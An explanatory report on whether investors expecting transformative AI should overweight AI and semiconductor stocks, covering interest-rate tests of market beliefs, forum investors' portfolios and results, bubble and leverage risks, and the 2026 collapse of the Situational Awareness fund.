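# Investing for transformative AI: buying AI and semiconductor stocks in expectation of advanced AI

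## Has the market already priced in transformative AI?

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Since about 2020, people on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum have debated what someone who expects it should do with their savings. The default is an index fund, which holds the companies in a market in proportion to their size. The alternative is to hold more AI, chip and computing stocks than the index fund does.

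Someone who owns an index fund already owns every listed AI company, so the return from buying more AI stocks should be compared with the fund's return. Suppose AI and chip companies make up 30% of an index, and a saver raises their share to 50%. If those companies beat the rest of the market by 10 percentage points in a year, the saver finishes 2 points ahead of the index fund, or 2 points behind if they trail by 10.

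Investors with a strong opinion have more powerful tools than buying shares. A short position is a bet that a security's price will fall. The investor sells borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less. An option is a contract that gains value when a price falls (a put) or rises (a call), and its buyer can lose no more than they paid for it. Leverage is total assets divided by the investor's own money, so an investor at 4x has borrowed three of every four dollars invested.

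For the extra AI stocks to pay off as a bet on transformative AI, five things must all be true:

1. The forecast is right.
2. Prices do not yet reflect it.
3. The gains reach companies that the saver can buy.
4. The saver can wait until the gains arrive.
5. The money is still useful afterwards.

(A stock can also rise because other people come round to a forecast that later turns out wrong. That is a bet on opinion, and the saver has to sell in time.)

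An investor could predict AI's progress correctly and still misjudge its effect on growth and profits. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about those economic effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they had different views of how fast AI would improve.

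The efficient-market hypothesis holds that prices already reflect available information, so nobody can expect to beat the market without taking more risk. For example, a hypothetical share might be worth $300 if transformative AI arrives and $80 if it does not. Ignoring risk and delay, investors who put the chance of arrival at 20% will pay $124 for it. A buyer who agrees with them gets a fair price, while one who puts the chance at 50% thinks the share is worth $190. To see the share as a bargain, a buyer must therefore think transformative AI is more likely than the investors who set the price do, and needs good grounds for thinking so.

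### The interest-rate test

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using the real interest rate to find out what investors believe, in the EA Forum post *AGI and the EMH*. The real interest rate is the interest rate minus expected inflation. Some governments sell bonds whose payments rise with inflation, and the yield on such a bond (the yearly return to someone who buys it today and holds it until it matures) is close to a direct measure of the real rate.

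Their reasoning starts with saving. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have little reason to save now. Neither do people who expect to be dead. If either belief spread, savers would lend less and borrowers would have to offer more. In its simplest form the rule is:

real interest rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

Impatience is the extra return people want just for waiting. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. At an aversion of 1, someone who consumes twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, an aversion of 1 and growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + 0% + (1 × 2%) = 3%. The rate would be 31% if growth were 30% a year, or about 13% if growth stayed at 2% but there were a 10% yearly risk of extinction.

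Nobody knows the date of arrival, so Chow and colleagues also built a version with probabilities. If transformative AI arrived in their model, humanity had a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of seeing growth jump from 1.8% to 30%. With no prospect of transformative AI at all, the model put the 30-year real rate at 2.8%. Various forecasts raised it by these amounts:

| Chance of transformative AI | Rise in the 30-year real rate |
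|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual US 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that investors gave transformative AI a very low probability within ten years, and not a high one within thirty to fifty. Either this is evidence that transformative AI will arrive later, or investors were wrong and anyone who shorted long-term government bonds stood to gain once investors realised it. Chow and colleagues leaned towards the first explanation, because they estimated that $1 trillion was at stake in US government bonds alone and thought professional investors were unlikely to miss an opportunity that large.

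The rule has some support in the data. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compares real rates with professional forecasts of growth, using surveys from 89 countries. When forecasters raised expected growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average. This link is weaker than the worked example assumes, but a jump from 2% to 30% growth would still add about 14 points to real rates. However, changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the movement in rates. No country in the sample came near 30% growth, so applying the result to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the data. The evidence on extinction risk is thinner still and comes from individuals. For instance, people in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

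The US 30-year real rate has since risen, reaching 2.75% on 31 March 2026, Halperin said in Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). That was the highest in 20 or 25 years but within the historical range. The test is coarse because its result depends on the starting point. The rate rose 1.15 points from the end of 2022, about what the model adds for a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043, but it is still below the model's own baseline of 2.8%, which leaves no room for transformative AI. Halperin attributes most of the rise to monetary policy and the fight against inflation, and thinks borrowing for data centres has probably added something. He uses the test only to rule out the extreme case, in which investors confidently expect something like 30% growth soon, and concedes that 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

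### Who sets the rate?

The most damaging objection is that even investors who expect transformative AI may have no reason to bet on it. A contract that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives would be worthless to whoever holds it on the last day before, since they will soon be dead or too rich for $100 to matter. Nobody would therefore buy it that day, so nobody would buy it the day before to resell, and so on back to today. A critic on the EA Forum argued from this that a well-informed investor would spend a little more rather than bet on interest rates, and that tens of millions of people would have to do the same to move a world market.

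A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to the original post, made a similar point about incentives. The reader argued that firms pay analysts to judge whether one stock is cheaper than another, but nobody pays them to estimate whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% so that a client can decide whether to spend their savings now.

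Chow and colleagues had already answered part of this. A bet on higher rates pays as soon as other investors change their minds, which could be years before the technology arrives. An investor would reject the bet only if they expected both an overnight AI takeover and a market that didn't react beforehand. That seems right, but it changes what the test measures. The rate then depends on when the wider public will start to believe in transformative AI and save less, which even the best-informed investors can only guess. There is little sign of this shift yet. Horwich (2026) reports in *How is AI influencing interest rates?* that Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, doubts that many people connect a richer economy with being richer themselves.

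Another objection, made in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth can take different forms. Chow and colleagues accept two versions of this objection in their later paper. If AI brings a stream of new goods worth having, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become, and they will go on saving. The same holds if people care mainly about how much they consume compared with their neighbours. Neither exception affects the part of the argument about extinction.

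### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how bond yields moved around AI model releases, rather than the level of yields. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates, from November 2022 to December 2025, on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term US government yields fell around these releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

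To check whether chance could produce this result, the paper compares the release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates. After an adjustment for the number of bonds tested, the random dates did as well about 4% of the time over a window of 15 trading days either side, and 13% of the time over 30 days either side. The 13% result is too high to rule out luck by the usual 5% standard.

The fall in yields is surprising because faster AI progress should mean more growth or more danger, and under the simple rule either one raises yields. Yet the falls were concentrated around the 17 releases near which forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for general AI closer. Read literally, the simplest model implies that the average release cut expected yearly consumption growth by 0.049 points, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. In the September 2025 version of the paper, Andrews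 and Farboodi wrote that they had expected unusually large moves in no particular direction. They found moves of ordinary size, mostly downward.

Unequal gains from AI could keep interest rates low even if investors expect transformative AI. Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, built a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, 2026). In models of this kind, good news about AI can enrich the people who own risky assets while worsening the prospects of the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. Chow and colleagues considered inequality in 2023 but played it down, arguing that the rich have the most influence on asset prices. The disagreement is about whose saving sets the price of government bonds, which can't be determined from yields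 alone. If Maresca is right, a low real rate is very weak evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI.

Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, gives a reason to doubt that the releases carried news about transformative AI. He added models whose weights anyone can download, for 47 models in all. Yields fell by roughly 0.1 points around closed releases, rose by roughly 0.1 points around open ones, and barely moved when he pooled the two. The technology is much the same in both, so beliefs about AI progress in general don't easily explain the difference. He also found no meaningful difference depending on which way the Metaculus date had moved, although that split matters in the later version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. Bond traders may well react to new models, but it is unclear why.

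### From bonds to stocks

AI stocks may not be cheap even if the interest-rate test works and bond investors do dismiss explosive growth. Andrews and Farboodi note that AI companies could become very profitable without any lasting effect on economic growth, and stock investors may already expect this. According to Horwich, the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, rose 80% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and late July 2026, led by AI-related technology shares.

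Explosive growth might not raise the average stock price. A share is worth its future profits discounted at the interest rate, and faster growth would raise both. Suppose the economy grows at 30% a year instead of 2% for ten years, and a company's profits keep pace. Its profits end up about 11 times what they would otherwise have been. But if the real interest rate is 31% instead of 3%, investors also discount a payment ten years away about 11 times as heavily, so the two effects cancel. If people dislike uneven consumption more than this example assumes, interest rates rise further and the average stock falls. In either case, a company's shares gain from the boom only if its profits grow faster than the economy.

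Some investors may also buy AI stocks as insurance against losing their income to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen 2026), which an AI system wrote except for the preface, models how this demand pushes up the stocks' price. The model shows that the effect is possible but doesn't measure it. If the effect is real, AI stocks could be a poor bargain on average and still a sensible purchase for someone whose job is at risk.

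### Can a private investor beat the market?

The best-known attempt on the forums is by Wei Dai, who designed b-money, a forerunner of Bitcoin. He began as a believer in efficient markets, with all his money in index funds. Then he got lucky twice. In his 2014 post *Look for the Next Tech Gold Rush?*, Dai said he had registered the domain weidai.com in 2000 for his home page and later received an offer of $100,000 for it. In 2011, after reading about Bitcoin on LessWrong, he spent about $300 on a graphics card and electricity to mine it, and by the time of the post the coins were worth around six figures. He thought two such gains were reason to "update a bit" away from the efficient-market hypothesis.

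Commenters were less sure. One knew people who had registered domains in bulk and made almost nothing. Another compared the story to a friend's unopened Lego set, which now sold for about 500 times its original price, and said that most toys left in the box become worthless but nobody writes about them.

His next trade was deliberate. On 10 February 2020, with COVID-19 spreading and stock prices still climbing, Dai moved about 10% of his portfolio into S&P 500 put options that expired in April. They lost around 40% in the first week. Then the market crashed, and he recalls that at their peak the options were worth 30 to 50 times what he had paid. He sold some in stages, the rest became worthless, and he ended up with about 10 times his stake. The trade roughly doubled his portfolio, and he had risked only the 10% he put in.

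In February 2026, Dai estimated that his portfolio had grown about 9x over six years of trading, or about 4.5x after the initial doubling, while the S&P 500 gained 127%. Over six years, 4.5x averages about 28% a year compounded, against roughly 15% for the index.

That gap is large, but there are several reasons not to rely on it. The figures are rough because Dai traded through many accounts and could not cleanly separate returns from taxes, income and spending. They also leave out risk. A reader asked for his beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and his Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above a safe interest rate by how much returns vary. Dai tried to calculate both from more than 1,000 monthly statements, but gave up after finding a 20% drop between two statements that neither he nor two AI models could explain. Without those numbers, nobody can tell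 how much of the return came from taking more risk than the index.

Selection bias is also a problem. Dai suspects that a couple of other people in the community have done about as well but keep quiet for privacy, and those who tried and lost have even less reason to post. He traded more or less full time for the first two years, and returns became harder to earn as his portfolio grew, because he could no longer buy or sell enough stock in smaller companies without moving the price against himself.

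Dai's record also comes from looking for mispricing wherever he could find it, in shares and options, rather than from picking AI stocks. He turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for moral reasons. His best-known trade differs from a bet on transformative AI as well. In February 2020 the news was public, few professional investors specialized in pandemics, and the bet was settled within weeks, before the options expired. AI companies are now among the most closely studied in the world, and a forecast about transformative AI may take many years to settle. His record is decent evidence that prices can lag behind public information for a week or two, but much weaker evidence that they lag on AI in 2026.

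One commenter on the 2014 post expected AI to make the owners of the right assets very well off. They wondered about land, rare art and taxi medallions, but their main idea was to buy an index fund, which would give them a good chance of owning whichever companies gained.

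## Which companies would gain, and at what price?

An AI model reaches its users through a long chain of companies. A developer trains the model on chips that another company designed and a third manufactured, using machines from a fourth. The chips also need memory, a data centre and electricity. Faster AI progress should raise sales all along this chain. But a company keeps the extra money as profit only if competitors cannot undercut it, and someone who buys its shares gains only if the price did not already reflect those profits.

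### Who would keep the profits?

*Investment idea* (2020), a LessWrong post, argued that if AI models stay expensive to train and cheap to run, most of the profit will probably go to the companies that train them and to those companies' suppliers. In late 2022, however, Peter McCluskey, a stock investor who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, saw a 50% chance that one or more new startups would make DeepMind and OpenAI irrelevant. OpenAI, a leading developer, was also behind its own revenue targets for the last quarter of 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Associated Press article *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

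Chip designers can sell to every AI developer, whichever one wins. A commenter on the 2020 post chose Nvidia alone, reasoning that chip startups could not compete with it and that Google had no interest in selling its own chips. McCluskey thought Nvidia's fans underestimated the threat from chips more specialized for deep learning. He also thought the shares were expensive. In late 2022 Nvidia's price-to-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's profit per share, was about 55, compared with 17 for TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures its chips.

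TSMC has a technical lead that only Samsung comes close to matching, but a Chinese invasion of Taiwan is a risk to the company. In a LessWrong dialogue, *How to (hopefully ethically) make money off of AGI* (2023), the former trader Zvi Mowshowitz said he would not own TSMC even at a price that allowed for this risk. Noah Kreutter, who had worked in quantitative finance, held it almost entirely through call options, which limited how much he could lose if China invaded.

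McCluskey preferred the companies that equip chip factories because their machines make chips for every purpose, which leaves the companies less dependent on any one use. One of them, ASML in the Netherlands, has close to a monopoly on the machines that print circuits onto silicon. But factories buy equipment in waves, and McCluskey was holding back some of his money in late 2022 because he thought the industry was at a poor point in its cycle.

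Memory makers looked cheap by comparison. Samsung traded at under 9 times its yearly profit in late 2022, and one forum reader argued that AI would need memory as much as processors. Micron, an American memory maker, was McCluskey's favourite stock in *What’s the Current Stock Market Bubble?* (2025), after analysts raised their forecasts of its 2026 earnings by 78%. But memory chips from different makers are largely interchangeable, so profits can collapse once manufacturers build enough capacity to end a shortage.

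A data-centre company can grow quickly without its shareholders gaining much. McCluskey's example was Equinix, which rents out data-centre space. He expected its revenue to grow faster, but building data centres is so expensive that the company would have to sell new shares, and revenue per share would rise much less. He judged chip stocks a better bet on the same demand.

McCluskey expected solar farms to supply much of the extra electricity AI needs, so he bought solar companies and grid builders. Kreutter pointed out that energy and mining are more competitive businesses than chips, so a buyer should spread the money over more companies. In May 2026 solar stocks were McCluskey's favourites for new purchases because investors still weren't treating them as part of the AI trade. He may be right that they are cheap, but he had already waited more than three years for investors to change their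 view.

AI will also damage some companies. The dialogue mentions Chegg, a homework-help company whose shares collapsed in 2023 as students turned to ChatGPT. A forum reader suggested put options on Shutterstock, since image generators could already imitate common stock photos, but could not say how quickly its business would shrink. McCluskey named Walmart, a less obvious candidate. Its price-to-earnings ratio was over 40 in December 2025, although its sales had grown by only 1% to 6% a year for 15 years. He argued that such a price makes sense only if interest rates stay low, and that AI will raise them. Banks would be hurt too if they had to pay 10% on deposits while still collecting 7% on old mortgages. This part of his case depends on the disputed link between AI and interest rates.

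The companies that gain most may not be publicly traded. McCluskey offered $100,000 to Conjecture, an AI startup, which did not seem to want investments that small. Another forum user expected the best products built on advanced AI to come from startups that did not exist yet.

An AI company's value can rise a great deal before it lists, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic became the first major AI developer to sell shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Fortune reported that day that Sound Ventures, a venture capital firm, had turned $435 million into an Anthropic stake worth $7 billion. Public investors have done less well so far. According to Associated Press' *Stocks jump to close out erratic week* (2026), the shares were offered at $83, touched $115 on the first day and were at $91.88 by 27 November, so anyone who bought at the peak had lost 20% in eight days.

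Will Eden, a biotech investor who took part in the dialogue, was less worried about missing private companies, because a listed company might buy the winner and an index fund would hold shares in the buyer. That helps the saver only if the buyer pays less than full price.

### Three portfolios

| Portfolio | Main holdings | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| The 2020 basket | 40% Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google; 20% AI funds; 10% each in other cloud companies, graphics-chip designers, other chip companies and Chinese tech | Shared a 10% slice with AMD and Intel |
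| McCluskey, late 2022 | Chip and equipment makers, many of them small; solar and grid companies; a modest stake in Google | Left out as expensive |
| Kreutter's list, 2023 | TSMC, Microsoft, Google, Amazon, ASML and Nvidia | Included |

The 2020 post came out soon after GPT-3, an early large language model. It mainly argued that big technology companies already housed most AI development and the businesses supplying it. It also rated companies higher for having "shamanic" leaders, founders whose vision attracts money, which put Amazon ahead of Microsoft and Facebook ahead of Google. The post conceded that many of these stocks were at record highs. It said the early stages of an AI boom would look from the inside like a "FOMO-driven bubble", meaning one fed by the fear of missing out.

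McCluskey was planning for AI to reach roughly human level between 2030 and 2035. He expected markets to take months or years to react and preferred to buy too early rather than too late.

In the 2023 dialogue, Oliver Habryka asked what someone with at most 15 hours for research should buy. Eden suggested index funds because he doubted that such a person could know enough to beat one. Habryka found this too cautious and wanted to put 20% to 40% of his portfolio in a concentrated bet on AI. Mowshowitz agreed that someone who expects major changes from AI should own more AI stocks than the index does, and thought Nvidia looked cheap.

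Nvidia turned out to matter most. It earned $0.68 billion in the quarter to October 2022 and $65.3 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Earnings grew nearly 100-fold, so a share price of 55 times earnings was a bargain. McCluskey's caution was still reasonable given what he knew. Another forum user argued at the time that Nvidia was so obvious a choice that its price must already reflect the case for AI.

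### How the portfolios did

Commenters later tested two of the lists, weighting each company by its market value. Kreutter's six stocks returned about 60% a year. McCluskey's list returned about 36% in 2024, excluding six stocks that the testing tool did not cover.

The 36% return in the McCluskey test beat the S&P 500, which returned about 25% in 2024 including dividends, although the commenter who ran the test called the two roughly on par. But the test is weak evidence about McCluskey's own choices, because it weighted companies by market value. That puts most of the money into giants such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, in which he planned only small or modest positions, and very little into the small chip and solar companies that made his list distinctive.

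An AI fund that Eden looked up during the dialogue returned 12% in 2024, less than the index, so a saver who relied on the fund for exposure to AI would have missed most of the AI boom. The fund held less than 2% in any one company, and its largest holdings included Meitu, a Chinese photo-app company, and MicroStrategy, a software company best known for owning Bitcoin.

Another commenter objected that a 60% return could come from good choices or from taking more risk, since anyone can raise their expected return by borrowing to buy more of the index. The fair comparison is therefore with an index position as volatile as the six stocks. The stocks' Sharpe ratio, which is their return above cash divided by their volatility, was 2.0. If cash pays 5%, their annual volatility was about 27.5 percentage points, since (60 − 5) ÷ 27.5 = 2.

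Suppose the index returned 25% and varied by 12.5 points, roughly as it did in 2024. An investor who borrowed at 5% to hold 2.2 times as much of it would have taken the same risk as with the six stocks and made 5 + 2.2 × (25 − 5) = 49%. The six stocks still return more, but their lead shrinks from 35 points to 11.

These tests end before the large swings of 2026. Comparing the S&P 500 with the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite roughly extends them. The table gives price gains, excluding dividends, up to the closing levels of 2 December 2026 reported in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026).

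| Bought at the end of | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97% | 92% |
| 2022 | 93% | 136% |
| 2023 | 55% | 64% |

The Nasdaq is a fair stand-in for the 2020 basket, which was mostly large US technology companies. By that measure, someone who bought the basket at the end of 2020 did no better than an index fund, even though the forecast behind it now looks much better. Someone who bought two years later, after technology shares had crashed, did far better, so the purchase price mattered at least as much as the forecast.

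The Nasdaq is a poor guide to McCluskey's smaller holdings. In 2022 he owned a tiny stake in Everspin, a memory company that he considered a long shot. In *Progress Toward an AI Stock Bubble* (13 May 2026), he noted that Everspin had risen 408% since March on news that he thought could explain a gain of at most 40%. Trio-Tech, a small semiconductor company on the 2022 list, had gained 134% in three trading days on no apparent news. He was making money, but he took these jumps as a sign that a bubble was forming.

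### Is it a bubble?

A company can grow as forecast while its shareholders lose money. Suppose it earns $1 a share and trades at 60 times earnings, so a share costs $60. Its profits triple to $3 a share, but investors now expect slower growth and pay only 15 times earnings. The share is then worth 15 × $3 = $45, a loss of 25%.

AI valuations had a milder fall early in 2026 while earnings kept growing, Fortune (2026) reported in April. Analysts expected technology companies' earnings per share to rise 44% in the first quarter. In March, Rogelberg (2026) had reported an economist's view that the bubble in AI stocks was already over, in *One AI bubble has already burst*. Anyone who sold on that view missed a large rally that took the S&P 500 to a record high in October.

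Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $115.8 billion, but that does not show whether its sales will last, because its customers are borrowing more and more of the money they spend. The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). If the borrowers cannot earn enough from their data centres, they will buy fewer chips.

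The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published nine days after Nvidia's results, described AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for instance, a chipmaker invests in a customer that then buys its chips. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the Bank also thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures.

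Price-to-earnings ratios can hide some of this risk. Companies that own stakes in AI developers may count a rise in the value of those stakes as profit. By one estimate, such paper gains at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia raised S&P 500 earnings by about 12% in the first quarter of 2026. If AI valuations fell, those gains would turn into losses, and stocks would look more expensive relative to earnings even as their prices fell.

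### The fall of October and November 2026

The borrowing began to worry investors in October. The Nasdaq Composite lost 4.5% in the week to 16 October and the S&P 500 lost 1.9%, according to EconoTimes' *Nasdaq Drops 4.5% for Week as AI Infrastructure Debt Draws Scrutiny* (2026). On 22 October an index of semiconductor shares fell 6.7%, which EconoTimes' *Semiconductor Index Drops 6.7% as Nasdaq Slides on AI Spending Doubts* (2026) attributed to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. By the end of the month the Nasdaq-100, which tracks the largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange, was 10% below its October high.

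On 20 November the S&P 500 fell 3.7% and Nvidia fell 14%, according to Inquisitr's *S&P 500 and Dow enter correction as AI stocks sell off* (2026). The S&P 500 closed more than 10% below its record, and the Nasdaq-100 was briefly more than 20% below its own. Rennison (2026), in *Stocks Skid Into a Correction, as A.I. Worries Intensify*, listed several causes besides debt: the midterm elections had made new obstacles to building data centres more likely, supply shortages threatened some companies' growth, and Nvidia was in a leadership crisis. Stocks fell even though Nvidia had reported large profits three days earlier.

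The S&P 500 then gained 5.6% in a week, its best week since April 2025. On 4 December AI stocks dropped again. An hour before the close, Nvidia was down 8.1% and the S&P 500 was down 1.5%, although more of the index's companies had risen than fallen. Nvidia and a few others are so large that their falls alone can lower the index.

Investors disagree about whether this was the end of the boom or a pause. An undated article from The Wealth Advisor puts the Nasdaq-100 at 26 times projected profits, compared with more than 80 at the height of the dot-com bubble. The lower ratio is reassuring because it has less room to fall, but prices could also drop if profits do. The investment firm GMO (2026) expected the bubble to end badly, but in January it did not yet see the usual signs of a peak, such as a collapse in the most speculative stocks.

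McCluskey's record on timing is mixed. In December 2025 he named three things that could end the boom: regulation, a loss of faith in AI developers' profits, and military action in Taiwan. He bet that none would happen within two years. Doubts about profits emerged within a year, and on 20 November 2026 the Nasdaq closed below its level at the start of the year, although it has since recovered part of the loss.

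By May he was comparing the market to the one between late 1998 and autumn 1999, some months before the dot-com peak. He thought the top was at least two months away and would not have been surprised by two more years of growth. October's record fits that forecast, but so would a peak on almost any date up to mid-2028. He also expected one to three large falls before the final peak, on the scale of Amazon's drops of 45% in 1998 and 51.5% in early 1999, so he could not have taken even a crash as proof that the boom was over.

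He responded by selling gradually, and had been a net seller of AI stocks since April. He usually borrowed enough to hold investments worth 130% of his own money, but he had cut them to slightly under 100%. He guessed that his portfolio still moved about five times as much as the market.

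## How large a position can survive a fall? Leverage and the Situational Awareness fund

Someone who plans to give most of their money away has a reason to take more risk than someone saving for retirement. A second million dollars adds less to a retiree's comfort than the first, but a large charity with many donors can use both about equally well. Some effective altruists therefore argue that large donors should be close to risk-neutral. A risk-neutral investor cares only about the average outcome of a bet, not how widely the outcomes vary. If AI stocks have a high expected return, such a donor might want to borrow money to buy more of them.

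The Kelly rule gives a more cautious answer. It finds the position that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run:

position = expected excess return ÷ variance

Excess return is the return above cash, and variance is volatility squared. Suppose someone expects AI stocks to beat cash by 20% a year, with a volatility of 50%. The rule gives 0.20 ÷ 0.50² = 0.8, so they should put 80% of their money into AI stocks and keep the rest in cash.

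Beyond that point a larger position slows growth, because a loss does more damage than an equal gain repairs. Someone who loses 50% needs a gain of 100% to get back to where they started. The Kelly rule takes account of this by measuring growth in logarithms:

expected log growth = (position × excess return) − ½ × position² × variance

At 4x this comes to (4 × 0.20) − ½ × 16 × 0.25 = −1.2. The table shows what $100 would become after a year in different positions, if cash earns no interest and the investor trades constantly to keep the position at the same multiple.

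| Position | Median result | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4x | $106 | $108 |
| 0.8x | $108 | $117 |
| 1.6x | $100 | $138 |
| 4x | $30 | $223 |

A risk-neutral donor would choose 4x leverage. A few enormous wins raise the average to $223, even though the median investor loses 70%. After five years the average would be about $5,500 and the median 25 cents. But the few winners would probably win during a boom that also enriched other donors with AI stocks, and their charity might then have more money than it could use well. The argument for risk-neutrality is stronger when other donors haven't made the same bet.

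The Kelly rule also depends on a guess about returns. If the true excess return is 10% instead of 20%, the right position is 0.4x, and an investor at 0.8x gets no extra long-run growth for the risk. Cautious investors often hold half the Kelly position, which in the example still earns three quarters of the growth. To justify 4x at this volatility, an investor would have to expect AI stocks to beat cash by 100% a year.

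### How a forced sale works

Real investors can't always trade at the market price, especially when they owe money. A margin call is a lender's demand that a borrower add cash or sell holdings after the assets securing the loan fall in value.

Suppose an investor with $100 borrows $300 to buy $400 of stock. The stock falls 15%, to $340. The investor still owes $300, so only $40 of their own money is left and their leverage has risen from 4x to 8.5x. To get back to 4x, they can hold only $160 of stock, so they have to sell $180, more than half of what they own. If they sold all $340 at 10% below the market price, they would raise $306 and have $6 left after repaying the loan.

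A 25% fall wipes out an investor at 4x leverage. At 2x it takes a 50% fall, and at the 1.3x that McCluskey usually used it takes 77%. An investor without debt can wait to see whether prices recover.

### The rise of Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner had no professional investing experience when he started his fund. He had worked for the philanthropic FTX Future Fund and then for OpenAI, which fired him in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He disputes OpenAI's account. That June he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting that AI would advance much faster than most people expected.

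He founded Situational Awareness, an investment firm named after the essay, in September 2024. It started with about $225 million. According to *Situational Awareness LP* (kiankyars, 2026), the anchor investors were Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross. The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025. By October it was managing $1.5 billion, according to *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025).

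Aschenbrenner invested mostly in companies that supply AI developers. Fortune (2026) reported in March that his largest disclosed holding was Bloom Energy, which makes fuel cells, and that he had also invested in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Cipher Mining, a crypto-mining company. He also had a large private stake in Anthropic.

Outsiders knew about the fund's listed holdings from its 13F filings, the quarterly US disclosures in which large managers report their US-listed shares and some options. A 13F omits most short positions, foreign shares, private stakes and borrowing, and managers have 45 days after the end of the quarter to file it. The latest filing therefore shows only part of a portfolio, as it stood up to four and a half months earlier.

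The filing for the first quarter of 2026 was especially easy to misread. It listed about $8.5 billion of put options on chip stocks, but a 13F values an option at the worth of the shares it covers. A put on $100 million of shares might have cost only $5 million. *How Leopold Aschenbrenner Turned an AI Manifesto Into a $13.7 Billion Bet* (Deep Signal, 2026) treated the fund's downside positions as hedges. But if the $13.7 billion includes the puts at the value of the shares they cover, well over half of it was bet against chip stocks. The filing didn't show how long Aschenbrenner would keep the puts.

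The fund was up about 270% for the year by the end of May and 439% by the end of June. This is how $100 invested on 1 January 2026 would have done:

| Date | Value |
|---|---|
| End of May | $370 |
| End of June | $539 |
| End of July | about $178 |
| End of September | $189 |

The June figure implies that the fund gained 46% in one month. It would have to gain another 185% to get back from $189 to $539.

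### July 2026

AI stocks were already falling when Aschenbrenner wrote to his investors on 24 July. He argued that lower prices made it the best time to buy since early 2025, according to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*, which summarized a Financial Times report. He also invited them to put in more money by 1 August.

The following week the banks issued margin calls. Investors had begun to doubt that spending on AI infrastructure would pay off, and the memory makers SK Hynix and SanDisk fell 30%. *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a spiral in which Aschenbrenner sold stock to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. He tried to sell $3.5 billion of his Anthropic stake to the venture firms Sequoia and Greenoaks, but the sale did not go through.

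Ken Griffin's hedge fund Citadel bought most of Situational Awareness's listed portfolio before the market opened on Thursday 30 July, at more than 10% below market value. Calcalist put that portfolio at roughly $16 billion. At that value, the discount alone cost Situational Awareness at least $1.6 billion, about a sixth of the $10 billion it had left. The fund used the proceeds to repay lenders and kept its private holdings.

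According to Reuters reporters Sen and Saini, Aschenbrenner told investors that day, "We came closer to permanent capital impairment than is acceptable to us." He put the July loss at 67%.

The sale came just before some of the stocks rebounded. Citadel also missed part of the recovery, because it shed more than 80% of the risk within three weeks while the shares kept rising, according to Bawa (2026), *Citadel Bought Situational Awareness's Book "With Conviction"*. But Citadel had bought at a discount and could choose when to sell.

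### Lenders, crowding and the wrong hedge

Banks had made it easy for the fund to borrow too much. Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Bank of America financed it, and some firms offered to lend four to five times its capital, according to NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions*, a syndicated report. Barclays turned Aschenbrenner away because so much of the fund was in one sector, and Jefferies declined because of the fund's hedging.

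Once prices fell, each bank had a reason to demand its money before the others did. Semafor compared the episode to the 2021 collapse of Archegos, an investment firm that had also borrowed heavily to buy a few stocks. In that collapse, the banks that moved slowly took the losses, and some tightened their limits afterwards. Aschenbrenner called his own episode a "bank run". The term is partly fair, since a fund that could survive if every lender waited may fail if one doesn't, but he chose loans that the banks could call in at short notice.

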